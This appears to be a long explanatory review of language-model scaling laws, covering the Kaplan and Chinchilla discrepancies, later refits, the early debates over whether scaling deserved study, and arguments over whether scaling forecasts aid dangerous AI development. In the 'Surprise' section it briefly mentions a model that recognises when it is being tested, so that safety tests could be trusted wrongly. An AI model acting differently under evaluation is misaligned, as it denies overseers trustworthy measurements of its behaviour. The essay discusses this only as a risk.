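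Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common reference point, but it only minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text. Matching the performance of a Chinchilla-optimal model this way takes more compute in training, but the smaller model then takes less compute to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

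Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. The learning rate sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all runs, so a short run ended before its learning rate had fallen. This made training on little data look less effective than it was.

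Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested that explanation. They recreated OpenAI's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing after another and measured the exponent for parameters each time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
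|---|---|
| OpenAI's approach | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Learning-rate decay made little difference to the exponent. In the last row, the team reached DeepMind's result with a constant learning rate. Decay does lower the loss, and by more in larger runs, but it barely changes which model size is best. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right exponent, but they seem to have been wrong about why OpenAI's was different.

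Counting the output layer mattered more. This layer converts the model's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and it is as large as the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues excluded both because this gave a cleaner trend across models of different depths. A table for 50,257 tokens makes up only about 5% of the parameters in a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, but 94% in one with two layers and a width of 128. The smallest models therefore used far more compute than OpenAI's count suggested, and the undercount made the best model size appear to start very low and grow very fast.

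The warmup, a period usually included at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from zero, caused a similar distortion. OpenAI's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For a small model, that could be longer than the ideal length of the whole training run. Small models had to process extra text to finish the warmup, which made small budgets seem to need a lot of data, so the amount needed seemed to hardly grow as budgets increased.

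The last correction concerned the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. OpenAI used about half a million tokens, so the smallest models were adjusted only a few hundred times. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model, and a suitable setting for the optimizer's averaging. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, their law then predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

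*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. It used DeepMind's formula to simulate training runs for models of the sizes OpenAI had used, then excluded embeddings from the parameter counts. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. In a small experiment with models of at most 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when the count included embeddings and 0.74 when it did not.

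This paper attributes most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues also attribute a large share to warmup and tuning. The explanations differ because they address different numbers. OpenAI's uncorrected exponent was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues reduced to 0.73 with a mathematical adjustment for batch size. Miscounting parameters can account for nearly all of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73, but not of the gap between 0.50 and 0.88.

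Each of these problems fades as models grow. The output layer becomes a small part of the total, 3,000 steps becomes a reasonable warmup, and the exact settings matter less. These problems distorted mainly OpenAI's measurements of small models, and extrapolating from those measurements extended the distortion to larger models, where its causes no longer applied.

Tuning the small models also made loss easier to predict. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned runs and poorly for the others. They used their laws to choose the size, batch size and learning rate of one more model, trained with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit. Its loss, 2.943, fit the predicted trend. Three times the compute is a short extrapolation, though, and all of their models were small by DeepMind's standards.

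### Errors in the third method

DeepMind's three methods did not quite agree. The first two implied about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the published formula implied about 70. Under that formula, the best split makes 0.34 × the size penalty equal to 0.28 × the data penalty. For Chinchilla, the first product is 0.028 and the second is 0.046, so by this formula even Chinchilla was too large.

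Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated without access to the original data. They took a graph from the DeepMind paper, read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and worked out its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

loss = 1.82 + 482/parameters^0.348 + 2,085/tokens^0.366

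They identified two faults in the original. First, the paper rounded the exponent for tokens to 0.28 from the 0.2849 recorded in comments in its source file. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%. Second, the program that searched for the best-fitting constants averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the search stopped too soon. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

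The early stop also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for parameters. They had estimated the range by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on many random samples of the runs to see how much the answer varies. Because each search stopped almost where it started, the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had fewer than 500. Besiroglu's team estimated the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

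*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the exercise with a more precise method of reading the graph. It estimated the exponent at about 0.50, with a range more than forty times as wide as the published range.

The correction changes the predictions for the two large models:

| | Gopher, published formula | Chinchilla, published formula | Gopher, refitted | Chinchilla, refitted |
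|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

With the refitted formula, both sides of the condition for the best split equal 0.028 for Chinchilla. The best model for Gopher's budget would have about 72 billion parameters, close to the size of the model DeepMind built. The correction therefore strengthened the study's main conclusion, because it brought the third method's result close to those of the other two.

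Refitting the formula shrinks Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher from 0.057 to 0.026. The published and refitted versions differ by only 2% on Chinchilla's total loss, but the amount of that loss that further scaling could remove falls by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16. The second difference matters much more when using the formula to decide whether a larger model is worth the money.

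### Extrapolating with and without a floor

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their formulas, which have no irreducible loss, must eventually fail, and they tried to estimate where. If developers followed their advice, training data would grow so slowly that, according to the data formula, loss could fall only as compute^(−0.03). The compute formula predicted that loss would fall as compute^(−0.05), so it would eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 later used more than a third of that compute.

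The next table extends GPT-3's trend and the two versions of the Chinchilla formula to larger budgets. The Chinchilla columns assume the best split at each budget.

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | GPT-3's trend, no floor | Chinchilla formula, published | Chinchilla formula, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.78 | 1.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 1.72 | 1.83 |

Over the first thousandfold increase, the law without a floor predicts a 28% fall in loss, while the refitted law predicts 6%. Both kinds of formula fitted the models they came from well, but neither study included training runs at anything like these budgets.

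Only the decline within each column is informative, not its starting level, because OpenAI and DeepMind used different training texts and tokenizers, and loss per token depends on both. The first row therefore does not mean that GPT-3 was a better model than the Chinchilla formula would predict. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model has to predict more text at each step. Dividing the loss by the length of the text corrects for this. For example, a loss of 2.0 per token is 0.72 bits per byte if a token averages four bytes, and 0.58 if it averages five. Loss per byte still depends on the choice of text. On the Pile, Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte for computer code and 1.11 for a set of mathematics problems.

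*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* also fitted a law without a floor to its imaginary small models. The exponent for compute was 0.066 to 0.069, less than half its value in the formula that had generated the losses. These figures are close to the 0.057 that OpenAI measured before its batch-size adjustment. The simpler law fitted well over that range of sizes with embeddings left out, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues chose it.

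Researchers still use both forms. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the IsoFLOP method to find the best model sizes but fits the resulting losses with a straight line on logarithmic axes. Such a fit can be adequate for comparing designs within the measured range.

Adding a floor does not fully solve the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their results still curved slightly on logarithmic axes, so fits to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data gave different lines. They took this as a sign that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than they had predicted. *Skaling* proposes a formula that combines features of the OpenAI and DeepMind versions. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one for 99.8%, but the Chinchilla formula's error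 was about three times as big when predicting larger models. On the runs furthest beyond the fitted data, the two formulas had almost equal errors.

### What a scaling study needs to record

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many left out details needed to reproduce their conclusions. It also varied the choices made in fitting, using both existing and newly trained models, and found that the results changed easily. The survey offers a checklist for reporting but doesn't prescribe a fitting procedure, because nobody knows of one that always produces a good fit.

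The history of these two studies suggests that such a record should list the parameters and operations the researchers counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* recommends counting all of them and including a floor in the formula, and lists other studies that omitted the embeddings or the floor. The record should also include the range of model sizes and training lengths, the tokenizer and the test text. For each scale, it should include the batch size, warmup and learning-rate schedule, and whether the researchers tuned these settings for the small models.

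The record should also state how researchers fitted the formula, including the error measure, the starting values for the search and any runs they dropped. Hoffmann and colleagues used an error measure that gives less weight to runs far from the curve. When they set its threshold too high, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger, held-out runs badly. Reproducing their result therefore requires the threshold as well as the formula and the data.

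Researchers should publish the constants without heavy rounding, along with the loss of every run. Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover DeepMind's data from the colours of dots on a graph. They could do this only because DeepMind had published the graph as vector graphics, which record the exact position and colour of each dot.

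## The early dispute over whether scaling deserved study

Studies by Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 found that loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, but many researchers still doubted that scaling was a promising subject. Some expected the gains to run out, some thought the gains might continue without the models ever understanding language, and some considered the research poor science even if it worked. People on both sides often mixed up these claims, although evidence against one may not bear on another. For example, if a larger model reaches its predicted loss, the gains have not yet run out, but its designers may still have learned nothing about language.

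### The case from the history of AI

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made the best-known case for relying on computation. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, looked back on 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.

His argument starts from the falling cost of computation. Far more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, but researchers usually work as if the amount were fixed. They therefore improve their systems by adding their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge can make a system harder to enlarge. Eventually a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes that system by using the extra computation.

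Sutton drew his examples from four fields. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

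Sutton selected these examples after they had succeeded, and he did not count the general methods that failed to improve with more computation. His essay also contains no curve or number, so a developer could use it to choose a kind of method but not to estimate how much ten times the compute would improve a system.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than become less important. Image-recognition networks are convolutional, meaning their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from examples would need vastly more computation. People also choose each network's structure and training procedure, and put knowledge into the training data by labelling it.

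Sutton had acknowledged that vision networks keep convolution, so he and Brooks agreed on many of the facts, but they judged methods differently. Sutton compared how far methods improve as computation grows, while Brooks wanted to compare everything a solution requires, including human effort and energy. The later comparison of transformers with LSTMs partly supports both men. People designed the transformer, and it changed the slope of the loss curve as well as its height, which supports Brooks. But it is also a general method whose advantage grows with compute, which supports Sutton.

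### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern turned the preference for computation into a more specific claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay distinguished two views of how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

According to the strong scaling hypothesis, researchers need only find a simple architecture that they can enlarge uniformly and train ever larger versions on enough varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. According to the weak hypothesis, researchers must first find the right components, perhaps by studying the brain, and then enlarge and combine them. Compute matters under both views, but a researcher who accepts the strong hypothesis should use it to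 train one very large model, while one who accepts the weak hypothesis should run many smaller experiments to find better components.

Gwern attributed the strong version to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind, though the label was his, not DeepMind's. The distinction soon became less clear, as DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, and in May 2022 Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* described DeepMind as prioritising scaling. Today's chatbots fit neither version exactly, because developers pretrain a large, fairly uniform network and then add a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

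### From predicting text to reasoning

The most developed argument for the strong hypothesis explains why a model trained only to predict text might learn to reason. In outline, Gwern reasoned as follows:

1. Human writing depends on facts about the world, including causes, motives and logic.
2. A model first learns simple regularities such as spelling, because these reduce its loss the most.
3. Once it has learned them, its remaining errors increasingly involve passages that require knowledge or reasoning.
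4. A model can't memorise every such passage, so with enough data a general procedure becomes the more economical way to predict them.
5. Loss continues to fall as scale increases.
6. Sufficiently large models will therefore learn to reason.

Gwern illustrated the second and third steps with rough figures for the loss per character, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
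|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it treats all 256 possible characters as equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough for its sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

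Most of the fall in loss comes from skills that nobody would call intelligent, and later improvements are tiny by comparison. In one of Gwern's examples, a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle. Guessing at random adds one bit of loss, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the sentence, but any reader would notice the mistake. Errors of logic or common sense are rarer still and add even less to the average. If this is right, the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable.

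Arithmetic shows how the fourth step might work. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is easier at first. But the web contains far more sums than that, so a model that kept memorising them would run out of room.

The fifth step is too weak to support the conclusion. A model that predicted text as well as a person might have to reason, but this doesn't show that any affordable model will predict that well. Gwern himself acknowledged that there might not be enough text, the necessary model might be impossibly large, or the architecture might stop improving. A model might also keep reducing its loss by absorbing more facts without ever learning to reason.

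Gwern thought GPT-3 had largely answered these doubts. Its loss stayed close to the earlier trend, and although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, it could pick up new tasks, including arithmetic, from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected returns to be shrinking by the time models reached 100 billion parameters, and he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where the new abilities would appear. OpenAI's earlier work had predicted the loss but not the abilities.

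His estimates of future progress were less secure. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, which use natural logarithms. GPT-2's loss was about 2.30 nats, so it fell by about 25%. He also predicted that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss to 1.24. That figure comes from extending a trend with no irreducible loss, so it probably overstates the improvement.

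### Would the gains run out?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, published the most widely discussed argument against scaling in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Its central argument runs:

1. OpenAI's scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension.
2. These laws are observations about the models tested so far, and observed trends can end, as Moore's law on the growth of computer chips arguably has.
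3. Models larger than GPT-3 are already improving less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
4. Developers therefore have no good reason to expect that scale alone will produce trustworthy AI.

The first two points are sound. Loss and capabilities are different, and Kaplan and colleagues had themselves said that their power laws must eventually fail. But a developer can know that a trend will end without knowing when. A regularity that lasts for another thousandfold increase in compute is very useful for planning, even if it isn't a law of nature.

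The third point was the most testable, and Marcus took some of his evidence for it from DeepMind's report on Gopher. Within weeks, DeepMind's results for Chinchilla showed that Gopher's disappointing performance came at least partly from training too large a model on too little text. Loss has continued to fall since 2022, according to METR's analysis of OpenAI's models, although better methods and data may account for part of the decline. The essay's title was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop.

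Marcus has since emphasised a different claim, that more data and compute alone would not lead to AGI. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he accepted that scaling had "undeniably helped" but maintained that it had not solved the problems he listed. In a later post, he said that he had written the essay too soon and that its main point was the one about AGI. That claim could be true even if every forecast of loss is accurate. It is also hard to test with current systems, because developers now add reinforcement learning and tools such as calculators, so the success of these systems doesn't show that enlarging a text predictor would have been enough.

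It also doesn't show that Marcus's own proposal was necessary. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to any input, as a calculator does with any numbers. One of his examples was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. The best symbolic program scored about three times as high as the best neural one. The neural entries played badly, but a single contest can't show how they would have played with more compute.

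Brooks expected physical limits to end the gains. Some chip designers were reporting that the time needed to double the computation on a chip was growing from one year to twenty, and more powerful machines were using more electricity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This challenged Sutton's argument, which relied on computation becoming cheaper. Language models still grew, because companies could also buy more chips.

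Even people who believed in scaling found its other consequences hard to predict. In 2022 Gwern correctly expected further progress, but he also expected large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important mistake, since the success of ChatGPT pushed those companies to release their own chatbots. He also predicted that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images, but by 2025 he listed this as unproven.

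### Can a text predictor understand language?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did not base their case on a trend ending. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, whatever its size. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

They use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by using an expression, and it concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents, meaning is a relation between them:

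M ⊆ E × I

Each member of M is a pair (e, i), an expression and an intent that it can be used to convey. Understanding means working out i from e. The argument is then short:

1. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents.
2. Expressions alone do not provide enough information to learn how they are paired with intents.
3. The model therefore cannot learn M.
4. More text does not help, because it supplies only more expressions.

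Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can only send vague praise. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it can't connect the words to objects.

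A second example replaces English with the programming language Java. A model is trained on every Java program on a large public website, but not on what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller consider it plainly unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because its training data lacked the necessary information.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Gwern denies. He argues that text contains so many traces of the world that a good enough predictor would have to reconstruct much of that world. Both sides accept that the model is trained only to predict text, but they disagree about how much it can learn that way.

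Part of this disagreement is testable, because Bender and Koller also predicted what such models could not do. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", and none of the five continuations they got contained the right answer. They argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, announced less than six weeks before the conference that published their paper, could do simple arithmetic, though unreliably. It had learned from text prediction alone, so their prediction failed.

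This failure does not refute the definition of meaning, since one can still say that GPT-3 learned regularities among number words without connecting them to quantities. Bender and Koller argue similarly about translation. If programs trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, they write, then accurate translation might not require understanding. This position is consistent, but if a model can translate, calculate and answer questions without understanding, a developer can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict which tasks it will fail.

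The argument is also limited to learning from text alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from photographs, from interaction with people, or from data labeled with how one text relates to another. They also accept that a system could partly learn what Java programs mean if the code came with test cases that pair inputs with correct outputs. Many later models learned from images, or from reinforcement learning in which a program checked their answers, so their abilities are weak evidence about what text alone can teach.

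### Was it poor science even if it worked?

A model can perform well without teaching researchers much. Bender and Koller compared language research to climbing a hill, where steady progress upwards doesn't show that it is the right hill. Earlier generations of researchers had also felt they were making constant progress, first with hand-written grammars and then with statistics, until serious shortcomings emerged. High scores could also mislead. BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but did no better than guessing when researchers changed the questions so that particular words no longer gave away the answers.

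Brooks saw the amount of training data as a sign that something was missing, since a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs a great many. He also complained that only very large companies could afford the computation for many networks, leaving out individuals and even large university departments. He did not think this was a sustainable way to make progress. Marcus's Nautilus essay quotes Bender's complaint that excessive promises about models like GPT-3 crowd out other kinds of research.

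Gwern dismissed the objection about cost. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, a lot for a machine learning experiment but very little compared with large physics projects. He also argued that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists. This is a good answer to the worry that society can't afford such experiments, but it doesn't help university departments that lack the money. If only a few companies can train the largest models, other researchers must depend on them for results.

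Predicting from small models reduces this problem but does not remove it. Researchers outside OpenAI and DeepMind later found important mistakes in both companies' scaling laws without training any very large models. But they could not have trained GPT-3 to see whether its loss followed the trend. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, reported that more and more AI researchers were working in companies, where the necessary hardware was easier to get (AAAI, 2025).

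Scaling research is better judged as science by whether other people can check and use its findings, because better models can't settle the question. The record so far is mixed. Scaling laws helped DeepMind choose a good size for Chinchilla, but the *(Mis)Fitting* survey found that many papers on the subject are hard to reproduce.

According to Gwern, many researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of computing power for moderate gains, then two years later dismissed further gains from scale as obvious and "just engineering". He took this as a sign that they would not admit a mistake. But some may have held the second view all along, since a person can expect an experiment to succeed and still find it uninteresting.

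### What researchers believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) measured how common these views were in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had written at least two recent papers for the field's main scientific association, and these 327 were about 5% of the people who met that requirement. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and guessed how many others would.

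| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The 30-point gap in the first row was the largest in the survey. Enthusiasts for scaling were evidently much less common than their visibility implied. Gwern had complained in the month the survey opened that scaling was still a minority view, and the results suggest he judged the field better than most of its members did.

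However, the survey doesn't show that most researchers expected the gains to run out, because the first statement was very strong. It referred to any compute and data that could exist this century, and to every important practical problem in the field. Someone who expected larger models to keep improving for decades could reasonably disagree with it. And 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

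Respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think private firms had too much influence. The correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was the strongest between any two statements from different parts of the survey. Among academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Michael and colleagues warn that the sample may not represent the whole field, since 73% of it came from academia and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

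AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report, prepared by a panel of 24 researchers that included Brooks. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position.

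The 76% and the 17% from 2022 do not show a trend, because the earlier survey asked NLP researchers whether existing techniques could solve the practical problems of their field, while the later one asked a broader group about AGI. A system could solve every important problem in language processing and still fall short of AGI, for instance because it could not control a robot. Neither survey asked whether the next model would improve as much as its developers predicted.

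## The early dispute over whether scaling forecasts do harm

Some people who worked on AI safety worried that research on scaling would succeed, whereas the doubters in the previous dispute thought it would fail or teach little. Accurate forecasts might help developers build dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. An early version of this argument took place in the comments under a research proposal on the forum LessWrong.

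### A proposal to forecast agents that learn by trial and error

In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world with automatically generated maps and games. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and learning from rewards. They played a wide range of games with some competence. People compared the result to GPT-3 and debated whether it brought AGI closer.

Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner argued in *Proposal* that the comparison left out the complexity of the problem. A language model trains on the kind of text it will later handle, whereas XLand is far simpler than any real job, so extrapolating from it requires knowing how the compute needed grows with complexity. They gave the analogy of a GPT-3 trained only on basic English, whose scaling curve would be a poor guide to models of ordinary English.

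They proposed training agents with one algorithm while varying game complexity, network size, compute and the number of training samples. They wanted to find a law relating complexity to the compute an agent needs to reach a fixed standard, defined as scoring above a threshold on almost all of a large set of test games. They preferred this standard to an average score because high scores on some games could hide failures on others.

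Complexity includes the number of situations an agent can meet, the number of possible games, the number of available actions and the number of other players. To show roughly how the first three combine, the team counted the possible strategies in a very simple case. If a strategy assigns one action to every combination of situation and game, then:

number of strategies = actions^(situations × games)

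With 4 actions, 10 situations and 3 games, there are 4³⁰ strategies, or about 10¹⁸. Doubling the situations to 20 raises this to about 10³⁶. Real agents can treat similar situations alike, so the compute they need should grow much more slowly, at a rate the experiments would measure.

XLand was expensive to run and DeepMind had not released it, so the team sketched a cheaper version with points moving on a flat surface. They admitted that clean scaling laws might not exist and that real jobs might not resemble a harder XLand. One commenter noted that researchers had many scaling laws, but none for the dangerous abilities that mattered most to safety.

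### The objection and the reply

Meulemans and colleagues wanted better estimates of when transformative AI might arrive and what kind of system it might be, to help safety researchers choose their projects. If the compute needed rose steeply with complexity, focusing on very early arrival dates would waste effort. If complexity hardly mattered, safety researchers, who were mostly studying language models, should pay more attention to reinforcement learning.

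A commenter objected that the same law would show developers how much to spend on scaling and how much on other research. The commenter argued that even a little lost time would matter because the safety community's abilities seemed to be growing exponentially. The commenter also doubted that anyone could forecast AI accurately, or that people would change their plans much in response.

One of the proposal's authors pointed out that the last doubt weakens the objection too:

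1. If forecasts change nobody's plans, they can't speed AI up.
2. If they change developers' plans, they can also change safety researchers' plans.
3. Doubting their influence is therefore no reason to expect more harm than good.

This exposes an inconsistency in the objection but doesn't show that forecasts are beneficial. The author conceded that both groups might change their plans by the same amount and still produce a worse outcome, and agreed that publishing any results cautiously might be wise.

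The commenter also thought that successes change more minds than failures, because people can blame a failure on an easily fixed detail but can't explain away a success like GPT-3. The author answered that a disappointing GPT-4 would have been important news, and that good research on complexity could be similarly informative.

### Do developers and safety researchers gain equally?

The reply justifies publishing only if safety researchers gain at least enough to make up for the lost time. Suppose a forecast makes a dangerous system arrive in 54 months instead of 60. If safety researchers work at a constant rate, they lose 10% of their time, so the forecast has to make their remaining work about 11% more productive. If the rate of safety work doubles every two years, the lost months would have been the most productive ones, and the figure is about 24%. The proposal's author doubted that safety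 work was growing exponentially, so the two sides also disagreed about how much safety work would be lost with each month.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give reasons to think that developers gain more. They argue that scaling laws "de-risk" large models because a company can invest a predictable amount for a relatively predictable return, which makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution. About a year after GPT-3, organisations in several countries announced models of similar size in quick succession, though prestige was also a motive. Universities could not do the same. The largest freely available language models had 6 to 20 billion parameters, while the largest company models had 100 to 530 billion.

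Developers can also make better use of scaling laws' predictions than safety researchers can. A company selling a general-purpose model benefits from average improvement across many tasks, but a safety researcher may need to know about one harmful ability. Ganguli's team, at Anthropic, found that a model with 52 billion parameters could predict with 63% accuracy whether criminal defendants would reoffend. COMPAS, a specialised risk-scoring program, was 66% accurate. The model, which nobody had designed for this task, also showed a similar racial bias. Some harms do follow a trend, however. The toxicity of the models' writing rose smoothly with size, so a safety team could have used small models to anticipate it.

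Developers and safety researchers also overlap, though the argument treats them as separate groups. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several people who later founded the company developed scaling laws in 2019, and those results helped justify training GPT-3, which the same team led. The laws also convinced many of them that AI would advance very rapidly, which added to their concern about safety.

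### The wider argument in 2023

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, generalized the objection. It argued that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AGI should demand overwhelming evidence before deliberately speeding up public progress towards it. Its reasons were that such work already brings money and prestige, so people will easily find plausible excuses for it, and that one group can go ahead without the others' agreement.

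A commenter asked for numbers and supplied some. Let A be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Let B be how much their work speeds up AI, relative to working on capabilities directly. Let C be the harm from a month's faster AI progress, relative to the benefit of a month's safety progress. Then:

harm of safety research / benefit = A × B × C

The commenter put A at 1% to 10%, B at 0.1 and C at 10, but thought many people in AI safety would choose a much higher B.

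| B | Harm as a share of benefit, if A is 1% | If A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 0.1 may be reasonable for safety research on average, but it is probably too low for a good scaling law, which developers can use directly to plan their spending.

Later in 2023, Paul Christiano argued for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had encouraged the creation of the evaluation team that later became METR, and he wanted it to publish more about what existing models could and couldn't do. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI development. He was writing mainly about measurements of existing systems, so his arguments only partly apply to forecasts of larger ones.

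### Surprise

Christiano expected most of the risk over the next few years to come from people being caught unprepared. A company that underestimates its model may guard it poorly against theft, or trust a safety test without realising that the model can tell it is being tested. He thought outsiders would learn the most from published measurements, because people who work with models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do.

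Scaling laws, unlike test scores, probably do more to help AI developers than to prevent surprises. Developers learn little from a test score they could have guessed, but they can use a reliable scaling law to decide how to spend millions of dollars. Forecasts of loss do little to prevent surprises about particular abilities.

Secrecy can leave safety researchers unprepared too. One commenter on Christiano's essay observed that early programs for turning language models into agents had surprised many people concerned about AI risk, although a few had expected them. The commenter suspected that the safety community's policies of withholding information could make this problem worse, but still favoured keeping most of those policies.

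### Overhang

An overhang is unused room for sudden improvement. If companies spend billions on larger language models but only millions on the software that turns them into agents, a modest later investment in that software could abruptly improve the whole system. Christiano argued that using up this room early slows later progress.

He guessed that speeding AI up by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later on, because developers would already have made the easiest improvements. He also guessed that a day later on is worth about two days now, since researchers will have more dangerous systems to study. The half day regained is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 day, which cancels the loss. But he was sympathetic to estimates of the regained time from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0 the whole day is lost, and at 0.9 the net gain is 0.8 of a day. The argument gives a reason to think acceleration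 does less harm than it seems to, but it can't establish whether the overall effect is good or bad.

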